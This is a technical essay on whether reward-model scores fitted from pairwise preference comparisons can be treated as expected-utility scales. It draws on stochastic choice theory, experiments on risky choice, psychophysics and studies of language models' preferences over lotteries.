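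The comparisons are also enough to rank two policies when one differs from the other only by moving probability from worse outputs to better ones. In the running example, the policy with 10% W, 50% H and 40% C has a higher expected value than the reference policy under every increasing function of the scores, so all five raters prefer it. It is four times as likely to produce C as W, which is enough for the first four raters to prefer it to always hedging, but not for the rater with utility −1/w.

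### Luce's rule and expected utility

Both raters use a rule that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. Luce considered choices from sets of any size and imposed a condition now called independence from irrelevant alternatives. Roughly, the odds between two options must not depend on which other options are available. If a rater sees W, H and C together, C must still be three times as likely to be chosen as H. Luce proved that, as long as no choice is certain, this condition holds exactly when each option can be assigned a positive number and is chosen with probability proportional to it. For pairs, this rule is the Bradley–Terry model. With the worths of the running example, a rater who saw all three outputs would choose C 73% of the time, H 24% and W 3%.

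The options in Luce's theorem can be lotteries. The theorem then gives each lottery a worth, but doesn't connect it to the worths of the lottery's possible outcomes. Dagsvik observes that the worth could be any function of the lottery's probabilities, so even someone who violates the independence axiom can obey Luce's rule. To get expected utility, Dagsvik adds versions of continuity and independence that apply to majority choices, and proves that a lottery's worth must then be an increasing function of its expected utility. These assumptions don't determine which increasing function it is. Combining Luce's rule with expected utility therefore allows the whole family in the table, not just Rater A.

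Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak had proposed this combination in 1963 as the "Luce model for wagers". In their model, the probability of choosing a wager is proportional to ψ(expected utility), where ψ is positive and increasing. The model gives Rater A if ψ is the exponential function and Rater B if ψ leaves expected utility unchanged, a special case that Luce and Patrick Suppes named strict expected utility in 1965. *An Experimental Study of Some Stochastic Models for Wagers* (Becker and DeGroot, 1974), a reprint of a 1963 paper, describes an experiment designed to test such models, in which subjects chose among wagers.

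*Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets* (Ryan, 2015) takes the term "strong utility" from a 1960 paper by Marschak. Under strong utility, the probability of choosing one option over another strictly increases with the difference between their utilities. Both raters meet this definition if lotteries can be assigned any utilities, since B's choices depend on differences in ln E[w]. Strong expected utility also requires a lottery's utility to be the average of its outcomes' utilities, and only Rater A meets this requirement when the scores are used as utilities.

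Dagsvik identifies the extra assumptions that lead to each model. Rater A's model follows from a stronger independence condition on how often people choose one lottery over another. Rater B's belongs to a group of models in which multiplying all utilities by the same positive number changes no choice probability. Multiplying A's utilities in this way would make its choices more or less reliable. Adding a constant to every utility would change B's choice probabilities but not A's. If the worths rose from 1, 9 and 27 to 101, 109 and 127, B would rank all lotteries as before but would choose H over W only 52% of the time. In every case, the extra assumption concerns lotteries or the utilities behind them, so comparisons between finished outputs cannot confirm it.

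### Choices that almost always go one way

The counterexample assumed frequencies such as 75% and 90%, which raters can establish with a modest number of comparisons. Frequencies near 100% raise a difficulty even without lotteries. In Whitfill and Slocum's thought experiment, fixing a spelling mistake and fixing dangerous health advice produce the same score gap because both corrections win almost every time.

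Davidson and Marschak knew the problem from psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli. They cite an adage, which J. P. Guilford ascribed to Fullerton and Cattell, that differences people notice equally often are equal, "unless noticed always or never". Davidson and Marschak think the proviso matters just as much for utility. Someone will always take six cents over five, and a large sum over nothing. By Davidson and Marschak's own definition, the extra cent would then be worth as much as the large sum, which they call "intuitively absurd".

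Their theory therefore assumes that no choice probability is 0 or 1, and they designed their experiments to avoid pairs in which one option was certain to win. They considered writing the adage's proviso into the definition of utility, but this would have meant changing the axioms, and they didn't attempt it. Ryan says that Luce and Suppes did restrict their definition of strong utility to pairs in which neither option is certain to be chosen.

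Developers of reward models can't leave such pairs out so easily, because safe and dangerous answers to the same question are among the comparisons they most need. If the safe answer wins 99.9% of comparisons, the gap in score is 6.91. If it wins 99.99%, the gap is 9.21. A sample of 100 comparisons probably wouldn't distinguish these cases, because the safe answer would win all 100 with a probability of about 90% in the first case and 99% in the second. Usually each output is compared only once, so the gap depends on what the network has learned from similar pairs. If one side always wins those too, the gap also depends on when training stops.

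Intermediate outputs could help measure a large gap between two scores. Suppose there are five answers between the dangerous one and the safe one, each a little better than the one before, and raters choose the better of any two neighbours 75% of the time. Each of the six steps adds ln 3, or 1.10, to the score, so the whole gap is 6.59. The scores imply that raters comparing the two directly would choose the safe answer 99.86% of the time, a frequency that would take thousands of comparisons to measure. One of the conditions Davidson and Marschak use to prove that a utility function exists guarantees chains of this kind.

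For the spelling mistake, comparisons with an intermediate output may show that the direct comparison is misleading. Suppose raters are evenly divided between an original text and a reworded version. When a spelling mistake is added to the original, they choose the reworded version 55% of the time, because most of them care more about the wording. The Bradley–Terry model then implies that the correct original beats the misspelt one 55% of the time, a gap of 0.20. But when raters compare those two directly, the mistake is the only difference, and they might pick the correct version 99% of the time, a gap of 4.60. No set of scores fits all three frequencies. Ryan calls this a major limitation of models based on utility differences, because people rarely choose an option that is plainly worse than its rival in some respect and better in none, however small the difference. A reward model fitted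 mostly to minimally different pairs would give spelling too much weight, which affects the gambles that a policy accepts.

A chain of intermediate outputs would still measure distance in log-odds, and the choice of g matters more over long distances. The middle output in the chain is three steps from both the dangerous answer at the bottom and the safe answer at the top. Rater A would exchange it for a gamble between those two answers if the chance of the safe one were above 50%. Rater B would need a chance above 3.6%, and the rater with utility −1/w would need one above 96.4%.

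## The condition that would join the two scales

A rater who follows the Bradley–Terry model on finished outputs may have any von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utility u = g(s), where g is an increasing function of the score s. Ranking lotteries over outputs by their expected score matches the rater's own ranking only if g is linear, so that equal gaps in score are equal gaps in utility.

Suppose the running example has a fourth output, a very vague answer V that beats W in 75% of comparisons and loses to H in 75%. Its worth is 3 and its score is ln 3, about 1.10. The scores of W, V, H and C are then 0, 1.10, 2.20 and 3.30, equally spaced because each answer beats the one below it 75% of the time. If g is a straight line, replacing the wrong answer with the very vague one gains as much utility as replacing the hedged answer with the correct one. Both gains are 1.10 for Rater A, whose utility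 is the score, but they are 2 and 18 for Rater B, whose utility is the worth.

### The quadruple and midpoint conditions

Davidson and Marschak state two conditions on choice frequencies that together guarantee one scale for both purposes. The quadruple condition requires that, for any four options,

if P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d), then P(a, c) ≥ P(b, d)

where P(a, b) is the probability of choosing a over b. In the example, C beats H exactly as often as V beats W, so C must also beat V exactly as often as H beats W. Under the Bradley–Terry model both happen 90% of the time. Any scale on which choice frequency measures difference implies the condition, because u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) rearranges to u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d). Davidson and Marschak prove the converse for sets of options rich enough to supply intermediate ones.

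The options may include gambles. To define an even gamble without assuming that people judge probabilities correctly, Davidson and Marschak look for an event E that makes the person choose "a if E happens, otherwise b" as often as "b if E happens, otherwise a", for every a and b. A fair coin landing heads should qualify. Write ab for a gamble that such an event decides. The even-chance midpoint condition is

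P(a, ab) = P(ab, b)

so the gamble must lose to its better result as often as it beats its worse one.

With a rich enough set of options, the two conditions hold exactly when one function u both measures choice frequency and gives every even gamble the average utility of its results. The proof is short. By the quadruple condition there is a function u whose differences are equal whenever the choice frequencies are equal. The midpoint condition makes P(a, ab) and P(ab, b) equal, so

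u(a) − u(ab) = u(ab) − u(b)

and therefore u(ab) = (u(a) + u(b))/2. Each step can also be taken in reverse.

The midpoint condition for even gambles extends to gambles with other odds. A coin toss between C and the even C/W gamble yields C with a probability of 75%, and applying the condition again gives this toss three quarters of C's utility plus one quarter of W's. Further tosses can approximate any probability as closely as needed. This assumes that the person treats several tosses in a row like one draw with the same overall odds.

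### The test on Rater A and Rater B

Raters A and B agree on every pair of finished outputs, but only A meets the midpoint condition. A values the even gamble between C and W at 1.65, which is 1.65 below C and 1.65 above W. A therefore chooses C over the gamble with probability σ(1.65), or 84%, and chooses the gamble over W with the same probability, as the condition requires.

For Rater B, the gamble is worth 14. B chooses C over the gamble with probability 27/41, or 66%, and chooses the gamble over W with probability 14/15, or 93%. B fails the condition because the 14-to-1 odds for the gamble over W put its score at ln 14, or 2.64, instead of 1.65, the average of the scores for C and W.

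Davidson and Marschak derive a further test, in which the person chooses between two gambles. Under the same assumptions, P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) exactly when the person chooses an even chance of a or d over an even chance of b or c at least half the time. They observe that this result links two separate ways of comparing utility differences, choice frequencies and wagers. Since C beats H as often as V beats W, a rater who passes the test must be indifferent between an even chance of C or W and an even chance of H or V.

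Here are the frequencies for the two raters and three others who produce the same data on finished outputs:

| vNM utility | C over the C/W gamble | C/W gamble over W | C/W gamble over the H/V gamble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w² | 59% | 95% | 74% |
| w (Rater B) | 66% | 93% | 70% |
| √w | 74% | 91% | 63% |
| ln w = s (Rater A) | 84% | 84% | 50% |
| −1/w | 93% | 66% | 30% |

The cautious rater, whose utility is −1/w, places the even gamble at 0.66 on the score scale. Averaging the scores would overvalue the gamble for this rater, which is the opposite of the error for Rater B.

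### From even gambles to all lotteries

Blavatskyy (2008), in *Stochastic utility theorem*, gives conditions under which the probability of choosing one lottery over another is a non-decreasing function of the difference between their expected utilities. The central one is common consequence independence. Suppose two lotteries each have the same chance, 1 − λ, of yielding a common result c. If some other result d replaces c in both, the choice frequency must not change:

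P(λa + (1 − λ)c, λb + (1 − λ)c) = P(λa + (1 − λ)d, λb + (1 − λ)d)

The vNM independence axiom only requires that the preferred lottery remain the preferred one.

Suppose a rater chooses between H and the even C/W gamble, and a coin toss then decides whether the choice counts. If it doesn't count, the user receives W. Rater A takes the gamble 43% of the time. If the shared result is C instead of W, A still takes the gamble 43% of the time, because the shared result adds the same amount to both options' averages. Rater B takes the gamble 60% of the time when the shared result is W and 53% when it is C. B prefers the gamble in both cases, as vNM independence requires, but the change in frequency violates common consequence independence.

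Rater B meets the remaining conditions, which are milder. A rater must always choose one of the two options, and majority choices must satisfy a version of continuity. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that if a beats b and b beats c, each at least half the time, then a beats c at least as often as the larger of those two frequencies.

In Blavatskyy's model, a rater can choose the better lottery every time once the difference in expected utility is large enough. Dagsvik (2006), in *Axiomatization of Stochastic Models for Choice under Uncertainty*, characterizes a stronger model, in which the choice probability is continuous and rises strictly with that difference. The characterization relies on the quadruple condition and on what Dagsvik calls strong independence. Strong independence requires that if a beats b at least as often as a′ beats b′, this must remain true when the same lottery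 is mixed into all four options in the same proportion.

Rater B violates strong independence too. B chooses H over W more often than C over H. When a coin toss decides whether each option is replaced with C, B chooses the mixture containing H over the one containing W only 56% of the time, but chooses C over the mixture of H and C 60% of the time, so the order of the two frequencies reverses. For Rater A, mixing halves both score gaps, so the frequencies become 75% and 63% and keep their original order.

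### Two ways to fail

Raters may violate common consequence independence because they do not rank lotteries by expected utility, or because they do so with noise that depends on something other than differences in expected utility. *Stochastic Expected Utility for Binary Choice* (Ryan, 2019) splits the condition into two weaker ones that separate these possibilities.

Weak Independence concerns only majority choices. Suppose a and b are each mixed equally with some third option c. If the mixture containing a beats the one containing b more than half the time, then a must beat the even gamble ab, and ab must beat b, each more than half the time. Together with Blavatskyy's milder conditions, this ensures that there is a utility function linear in probabilities and that choice frequencies depend only on the two options' expected utilities. Rater A and Rater B both satisfy Weak Independence.

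Stochastic Symmetry extends the midpoint condition to every probability λ:

P(a, λa + (1 − λ)b) = P(λb + (1 − λ)a, b)

On each side of the equation, the two options differ by a shift of 1 − λ in probability from b to a. With λ = 0.9, raters must be as sensitive to raising the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 100% as to raising it from 0% to 10%. Rater A meets this requirement, choosing the higher chance 58% of the time in both cases. Rater B chooses it 53% of the time in the first case and 78% in the second, and so does not. Ryan proves that adding Stochastic Symmetry to the other conditions makes choice frequencies depend on differences in expected utility, as Blavatskyy's model requires.

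A failure of Weak Independence is more serious for reward modelling. Suppose most raters choose H over the even C/W gamble, but most choose the gamble when either choice has a 50% chance of being replaced with W. Then no numbers assigned to the outputs have averages that rank lotteries as these raters do. A taste for variety, like that of the developer who wanted more than one name for a cat, has the same effect. Ryan (2017), in *Random Binary Choices that Satisfy Stochastic Betweenness*, distinguishes such deliberate variation from noise.

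If Weak Independence holds and Stochastic Symmetry fails, the raters have a vNM utility, but the score is not on the same scale. As long as the Bradley–Terry model holds for lotteries as well as finished outputs, the utility is a nonlinear function of the score, and a developer who knew this function could apply it to the scores before averaging. For Rater B, the developer would exponentiate the scores.

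The logistic curve is an additional assumption. Blavatskyy's conditions and Dagsvik's strong independence do not determine which curve turns differences in utility into frequencies, and Dagsvik needs Luce's independence from irrelevant alternatives to obtain the logistic one. In the running example, with frequencies of 90% and 75%, H is 66% of the way from W to C under Thurstone's normal curve and 67% on the Bradley–Terry scale. The choice of curve matters more for lopsided comparisons. If H beat W 99.9% of the time instead of 90%, H would be at 82% under the normal curve and 86% on the Bradley–Terry scale.

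Comparisons between finished outputs can help choose the curve, because the normal curve predicts that C beats W 97.5% of the time and the logistic curve predicts 96.4%. They can also test the quadruple condition. But they can't test the midpoint condition, common consequence independence, strong independence, Weak Independence or Stochastic Symmetry, because these all restrict choices that involve a lottery.

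### Running the test on raters

A developer would probably learn little from a literal version of the midpoint test, in which raters choose between C and a coin toss between C and W, and then between the coin toss and W. Rater A takes the coin toss over a guaranteed correct answer 16% of the time, which hardly any attentive person would do. If real raters always choose C over the coin toss and the coin toss over W, both frequencies are 100% and the condition holds whatever the shape of g. Ryan (2020) points out in *Stochastic expected utility for binary choice*, the published version of the paper, that a departure from noise based on utility differences is hard to detect because people rarely make choices like Rater A's.

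The same observation casts doubt on whether any real person would choose like Rater A. A regards H as equal in value to a gamble that yields C two thirds of the time and W otherwise. If choice frequencies depend only on expected utilities, C must beat this gamble as often as it beats H, which is 75% of the time. A would then reject a certain correct answer a quarter of the time in favor of a gamble with a one-in-three chance of a wrong one. Rater B has the same problem with a different gamble. Ryan relates this problem to an objection by the psychologist Amos Tversky, who held that choice probabilities also reflect how difficult the options are to compare.

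The choice between the C/W gamble and the H/V gamble is a better test. Neither option dominates the other, and the result bears on averaging even if the noise model is wrong. If raters have a vNM utility and split evenly on this choice, then

u(C) + u(W) = u(H) + u(V)

so the equal score gaps, from H to C and from W to V, are equal utility gaps. Repeating the test with other sets of four outputs would show whether g is straight over the whole range of scores.

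To run the test, a developer would first have several hundred raters compare the finished outputs and look for four that are evenly spaced in score. Small errors in the spacing would change the result only slightly. If the true frequencies were 77% for C over H and 73% for V over W, Rater A would take the C/W gamble 53% of the time instead of 50%. The raters would then see all four outputs, learn that a coin toss will decide which of two answers the user receives, and choose a pair before the toss. With 200 such choices, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish Rater B's 70% or the cautious rater's 30% from an even split.

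Careless raters also split evenly, and reading four outputs takes more effort than reading two. The developer should therefore include checks with an obvious answer, such as an even chance of C or W against an even chance of H or W.

Davidson and Marschak's own experiment, with 17 students and small sums of money, suggests other precautions. They used dice with one nonsense syllable on three faces and another on the other three, and checked that each student treated the two syllables as equally likely. When students in a pilot study saw the same pair of wagers again, they almost always repeated their earlier choice, apparently from memory, so no student in the main experiment saw a pair twice. For model outputs, repeated judgments of a pair could come from different raters. Davidson and Marschak also offered no sure outcomes, in case people like or dislike gambling for its own sake, and the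 choice between the C/W and H/V gambles has none either. They played out about a third of each student's 319 choices for money, without saying in advance which. A developer could similarly send a real user the answer that the coin selects.

Pooling many raters' choices can misjudge the group's preference between lotteries, even when averaging each rater's own scores would be right for that rater. Suppose every rater ranks lotteries by the average of their own scores. Half of them choose C over H 99% of the time and the other half 51%, while all choose V over W 75% of the time. The pooled frequencies are 75% for both pairs, so the score gaps look equal and averaging the pooled scores would rate the two gambles equally. Yet the first half would take the C/W gamble 85% of the time and the second half 37%, or 61% overall. Opposite errors can also cancel out, as in a pool made up equally of raters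 like B and raters with utility −1/w, which would split evenly between the two gambles.

Ryan notes that common consequence independence and Stochastic Symmetry are less vulnerable to differences between raters. Each requires two frequencies to be equal, and if they are equal for every rater, they are equal in the pool. They can also be equal in the pool when they differ for individual raters, so a pooled pass is weaker evidence than a pooled failure. A developer could use the earlier example, in which a coin toss decides whether the choice between H and the C/W gamble counts. That version also avoids dominated options, but separating Rater B's frequencies of 60% and 53% by three standard errors would take about 1,000 choices in each condition.

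A clear pass on the factual question would establish a straight line only for that prompt. Using expected reward also requires the line to have the same slope on every prompt. To test this, a developer could tell raters that a user will send either the factual question or a request for a poem, with equal chances. One policy would answer with C or the weaker of two poems, and the other with H or the better poem. If the better poem beats the weaker one in 75% of comparisons, the score gaps are equal. If the slopes are also equal, raters should be indifferent between the policies. If most raters choose the policy with the correct answer, a unit of log-odds is worth more to them on the factual question than on the poem.

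## Evidence on whether choice frequency and risk attitude share a scale

In a direct test of the shared scale, the same people would compare finished outputs and then choose among gambles over those outputs. Most existing experiments cover only part of this, and those with human subjects mostly use money. Their results still help show which steps in the argument for averaging scores are supported.

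### Wagers for small sums

Davidson and Marschak tested their theory with 304 cards, each offering a student two wagers. They looked for cycles within sets of three cards because no student saw the same pair twice, so they could not measure how often a student would choose one wager over another.

Half of the 152 sets used three wagers, and a student who chose a over b, b over c and c over a produced a cycle. The other half compared increases in money. For example, one card offered a choice between an even chance of winning 24 cents or losing 6 and an even chance of winning 13 cents or 5. A student who maximizes expected utility and takes the first wager must value the increase from 13 to 24 cents more than the increase from −6 to 5. Two other cards compared these increases with the increase from 31 to 38 cents, so choices among the three increases could also form a cycle.

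Students choosing at random would average 19 cycles in 76 sets, or 25%. Davidson and Marschak predicted 10.45 cycles for students who satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, on the somewhat arbitrary assumption that all the choice probabilities this condition allows are equally likely. The students averaged 7.88 cycles for wagers and 8.12 for steps. The original text compares the percentages, 10.4 and 10.7, with the predicted count of 10.45, which makes the prediction look more accurate than it was. By the experiment's decision rule, 15 of the 17 students satisfied strong stochastic transitivity on each test. Cycles also became rarer with practice, falling from 13.4% of sets in the first session to 7.4% in the third.

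Simple habits might have produced this consistency, so Davidson and Marschak compared three ways of predicting a student's third choice in a set from other choices. They used only sets in which the first two choices made one answer to the third more likely under their theory. Predictions based on expected utility were correct 81.6% of the time, compared with 72.2% for predictions that students would take the wager with the higher average payoff and 69.0% for predictions that they would follow their usual taste for wide or narrow spreads.

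The results also suggest that choices are less reliable when two options are close in value. A cycle appeared in 20% of the sets in which the average payoffs on every card differed by at most half a cent, compared with about 9% of the other sets.

These results support a utility scale for wagers, but they don't connect it to choices between sure outcomes, which the experiment left out. Raters A and B would both pass the test on wagers, because each gives every wager a single value and chooses more reliably when the values differ more. Neither would systematically produce cycles when comparing steps. The students' attitudes to risk also varied. When they passed up the higher average payoff, twelve usually took the wager with the wider spread and five the one with the narrower spread. Becker and DeGroot also tested models of choice among wagers, so their experiment is mainly relevant to the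 same part of the argument.

### Is the noise model wrong, or expected utility?

The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden compared three accounts of why people choose inconsistently. In the first, people slip at a fixed rate, whatever the problem. In the second, which is Rater A's model, they choose by the difference between two expected utilities plus random noise. In the third, called random preference, a person's utility function varies from one occasion to the next, and the person always chooses the gamble with the higher expected utility under the current function.

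In *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice*, Loomes and Sugden (1998) had participants answer each problem twice. The fixed-rate account generally did badly. Rater A's model predicted more violations of dominance (choices of a gamble that is plainly worse than the alternative) than occurred. The same objection applied to Rater A's willingness to take a coin toss over a guaranteed C. Random preference allows no violations, but participants made a few.

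*A microeconometric test of alternative stochastic theories of risky choice* (Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden, 2002) fitted the three accounts to data from two samples of 46 people, each of whom faced 90 pairs of gambles. The paper combined each account with expected utility and with rank-dependent theory, which lets people weight probabilities unevenly. The best-fitting model used random preference.

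Random preference can be combined with the Bradley–Terry model. Sun and colleagues model each rater as adding a personal bias to each output's score. If the total is the rater's own utility and the biases are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. Under these assumptions, about 37% of raters prefer an even chance of C or W to H, almost the same share as for Rater A. But only the 3.6% who prefer W to C choose the coin toss over a guaranteed C, so the objection about dominance no longer applies.

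The comparisons still don't determine the scale, even though this result seems to support averaging scores. Suppose each rater's utility is the exponential of the same total. Taking exponentials preserves every rater's order, so all choices between finished outputs stay the same, but more than 60% of raters now take the gamble over H. Random preference therefore corrects Rater A's implausible choices but gives no reason to prefer A's risk attitude to Rater B's.

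A separate dispute concerns the independence axiom. In an experiment that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, 80% of participants preferred a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Expected utility doesn't allow one person to hold both majority preferences, because the second choice divides both chances by four, which also divides both expected utilities by four (with the utility of nothing set at zero).

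Noise complicates the interpretation. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) considers gambles that pay x with probability p and nothing otherwise, and distinguishes two ways of adding noise to expected utility:

additive noise: p · u(x) + ε

random expected utility: p · (u(x) + ε(x))

If all the chances shrink by the same factor, random expected utility predicts no change in choice frequencies, because the noise shrinks too. With additive noise, only the differences in utility shrink, so frequencies move toward 50%, as Rater A's did when a coin toss decided whether the choice counted. This shift can't reverse which option one person chooses more often, but it can reverse a group's majority choice if most people weakly prefer one option and a minority strongly prefer the other.

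Evidence on individuals is therefore more informative. In *Testing for independence while allowing for probabilistic choice*, Loomes and Pogrebna (2014) designed an experiment that allows for many kinds of noise. They found that, for most individuals, adding random noise to a theory that includes the independence axiom could not explain their departures from it. The standard assumptions of cumulative prospect theory, the best-known rival to expected utility, didn't explain all the behaviour either. They suggest that similarity between options may explain it better. For example, if 20% and 25% chances of winning look nearly the same, people may ignore the difference and choose the larger prize.

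If raters judge model outputs in this way, rescaling the scores before averaging would not help. A developer might still prefer expected utility as a standard for what a policy should do, but would need to justify the chosen utility by something other than its fit to the raters' judgments.

### A repair that separates the scales

The economist Nathaniel Wilcox proposed a different repair, called contextual utility. It keeps expected utility but measures differences relative to the range of outcomes in the choice. The probability of choosing L over M is

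F(λ · (E_L[u] − E_M[u]) / (u(best) − u(worst)))

where F is an increasing curve such as σ, λ sets the person's reliability, and best and worst are the extreme outcomes that either option could yield. Wilcox wanted a more risk-averse person to be more likely to choose the safer option in every suitable pair, which models with a fixed amount of noise don't guarantee.

Contextual utility has the awkward implication that the better of any two finished outputs wins with the same probability. If the options are C for sure and H for sure, the best outcome is C and the worst is H, so the difference in the numerator equals the range in the denominator. The ratio is 1, and C wins with probability F(λ). H beats W with the same probability.

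The raters in the running example choose H over W more reliably than C over H, so contextual utility with a constant λ cannot describe their choices. The difference in reliability would have to come from another source of noise, such as differences in how hard the outputs are to judge. We could then infer only the order of the outputs' vNM utilities from the frequencies. A noise model that improves predictions for gambles can therefore weaken the case for inferring utility from comparisons.

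### Strength of preference in people who also choose gambles

Decision analysts have studied a related question by asking people directly about differences in value. For example, they might ask whether replacing W with V is a bigger improvement than replacing H with C. Consistent answers yield a value function v, which measures strength of preference without using gambles or choice frequencies.

In 1982, James Dyer and Rakesh Sarin used v to separate two reasons for turning down a gamble. Suppose someone considers H exactly halfway between W and C in value. If this person demands more than a 50% chance of C before giving up H, the extra caution can't come from how much they value the three answers. Dyer and Sarin call such a person relatively risk averse, meaning that the vNM utility u is a concave function of v. Someone for whom u and v have the same shape is relatively risk neutral. ("Relative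 risk aversion" more often has a different meaning in economics, where it measures aversion to gambles over a given proportion of one's wealth.)

In a study published in 1983, Roman Krzysztofowicz measured u and v in the same people and found that the two functions generally differed. An exponential function described the relation between them well. Ale Smidts reached a similar conclusion in 1997 from interviews with Dutch farmers about price risk, finding that strength of preference and risk attitude are distinct.

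An exponential relation allows mild or large differences. If both functions run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, it has the form

u = (1 − e^(−cv)) / (1 − e^(−c))

where a positive c means relative risk aversion. At c = 1, someone who places H halfway between W and C in value requires a 62% chance of C to give it up. At c = 3, they require 82%. A negative c gives the opposite attitude, and at c = −3 a chance of 18% is enough.

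This research bears on reward models only if choice frequencies also measure strength of preference. In that case, the Bradley–Terry score s has the same shape as v, and averaging scores assumes that raters are relatively risk neutral, contrary to what Krzysztofowicz and Smidts found. Otherwise, the score lacks even this connection to utility. Judged differences are also harder to check than choices, because people face no consequences for saying that one improvement is bigger than another.

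### Perception as a common source

Discrimination and risk attitude could still come from the same feature of the mind, an idea that dates back to nineteenth-century psychophysics. Ernst Weber found that the smallest increase in a stimulus that people can notice is roughly a constant fraction of the stimulus. Gustav Fechner then assumed that all just-noticeable increases feel equally large, which implies that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus.

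Fechner assumed that just noticeable differences are equal steps in sensation, which resembles the step from choice frequencies to strength of preference. Sinn (1985), in *Psychophysical Laws in Risk Theory*, points out that Fechner gave no justification for this assumption, but reviews separate evidence from experiments in which people set intervals that look equal. Joseph Plateau asked painters to mix a grey halfway between black and white. Their answers gave a curvature of 2/3, on a measure that is 0 for a straight line and 1 for a logarithm. Joseph Delboeuf repeated the task more precisely by varying the black and white areas of a rotating disk, and found 1. J. P. Guilford's later repetition gave about 1.15.

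People judge differences in lightness to be roughly equal when they notice them equally often. This is encouraging for the first part of the argument about scores. A developer could run a similar test by asking raters which of several answers is halfway in quality between W and C, then checking whether that answer's score is near the midpoint of their scores.

Sinn's main interest is in what Weber's law implies for risk. Suppose a person's wealth and all their possible losses double. If people perceive only proportions, the problem looks the same to them, so the highest price they would pay for insurance should double too. Sinn shows that the vNM utility of wealth w must then be

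w^(1−ε) / (1 − ε), or ln w when ε = 1

up to a positive affine transformation. The constant ε is the person's relative risk aversion in the economists' sense, and Weber's law doesn't fix its value.

In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli argued that equal proportional gains in wealth bring equal gains in utility, which makes utility logarithmic in wealth. Sinn considers it a mistake to equate this felt utility with vNM utility, because two people who value riskless amounts of wealth identically may choose differently between gambles. Following Wilhelm Krelle, Sinn maps wealth to felt utility and then felt utility to vNM utility. If felt utility is ln w, the second mapping is linear only when ε = 1 and is otherwise exponential, as Krzysztofowicz found for strength of preference.

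The same mathematics describes the five raters who agree on every finished output, if w is an output's worth instead of a person's wealth and the score ln w replaces felt utility. Their utilities w², w, √w, ln w and −1/w correspond, up to a positive constant factor, to ε = −1, 0, 1/2, 1 and 2. Rater A, whose utility is ln w, is Bernoulli's case. If Weber's law applied to worth, it would limit the possible utilities to this family, but it would not single out Rater A's.

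### Risk aversion from imprecise perception

Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford link noise and risk attitude more closely in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2021). In their model, people value money in proportion to its amount but perceive amounts imprecisely. The error has standard deviation ν on a logarithmic scale, so people confuse $20 with $22 as easily as $200 with $220. People allow for this error by adjusting each perceived amount toward the amounts they usually encounter, whose logarithms have standard deviation σ.

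A person who chooses between C dollars for sure and a chance p of X dollars then takes the gamble with probability

Φ((ln(X/C) − (1/β) · ln(1/p)) / (√2 · ν)), where β = σ²/(σ² + ν²)

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With perfect perception, β is 1 and the person accepts an even chance of X whenever X is more than twice C. Suppose perception is noisy enough to make β = 0.8. The person adjusts large amounts downward and small amounts upward, so X looks less impressive next to C than it is. X must now be about 2.38 times C.

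The same noise therefore makes choices less reliable and people more averse to risk. The model also predicts that choice frequencies depend on the ratio of the risky prize X to the certain amount C instead of their difference, which Khaw, Li and Woodford confirmed in their experiment. The model is the strongest argument that choice frequency and risk attitude have a common source, since one parameter governs both how often people reverse a choice and how large a prize they demand.

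However, choice frequency and risk attitude can have a common source without sharing a scale. When p = 1, both options are sure sums and the formula becomes Φ(ln(X/C)/(√2 · ν)). Comparisons between sure sums therefore give scores proportional to the logarithm of money, on Thurstone's scale. Someone who chose by averaging these scores would reject every gamble with any chance of paying nothing, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. But the people in the model accept such gambles whenever the prize is large enough. A researcher who knew ν and σ could predict their choices, but not by averaging the scores.

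The model also makes it less clear whether a policy should copy the raters' caution. If raters avoid a gamble only because they misperceive how good its results are, they might not want a policy to repeat the mistake.

### Language models as choosers

Language models increasingly act as judges during training, and researchers can ask them thousands of questions about both sure outcomes and gambles. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) came close to directly testing whether choice frequency and risk attitude share a scale. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. For most experiments, they asked a model each question ten times, and they presented the options in both orders.

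Mazeika and colleagues fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which each outcome has its own average utility and variance, then added lotteries to the comparisons. Some lotteries had explicit probabilities, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. Others had implicit probabilities, such as "a Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028", which covers several possible winners. The researchers used the language model's choices to fit a utility for each lottery, then compared it with the average utility of the lottery's possible results.

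This is another form of the midpoint test. On the gamble with equal chances of C and W, Rater A would have no error and Rater B would have an error of 0.99.

The average absolute error was smaller for more capable models. Its correlation with accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, was −87% for lotteries with stated probabilities and −68% for implicit lotteries. With stated probabilities, the error was about 1.0 for the weakest models and about 0.3 for the strongest, on a scale where most utilities lie between −3 and 3. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models increasingly behave like expected utility maximizers, and that the results for implicit lotteries reflect more than an ability to do arithmetic with stated probabilities.

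This is the most direct evidence for averaging, at least for models as choosers. But an error of 0.3 is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart the outcomes of each lottery were. Rater B's error of 0.99 for the C/W gamble shrinks to 0.14 for an even chance of H or V, because almost any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance. An average of absolute errors also doesn't show their direction. Errors scattered around zero would suggest noise, whereas lotteries that consistently scored above the average of their outcomes would suggest a utility like Rater B's.

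The separate variances also make it harder to apply the result to reward models. A lottery or an outcome with a large variance wins close to half its comparisons even when its average utility is far from its rivals'. The Bradley–Terry model has no separate variances, so it would fit the same frequencies with small gaps between scores. The average utilities could therefore pass the test while Bradley–Terry scores fitted to the same choices failed.

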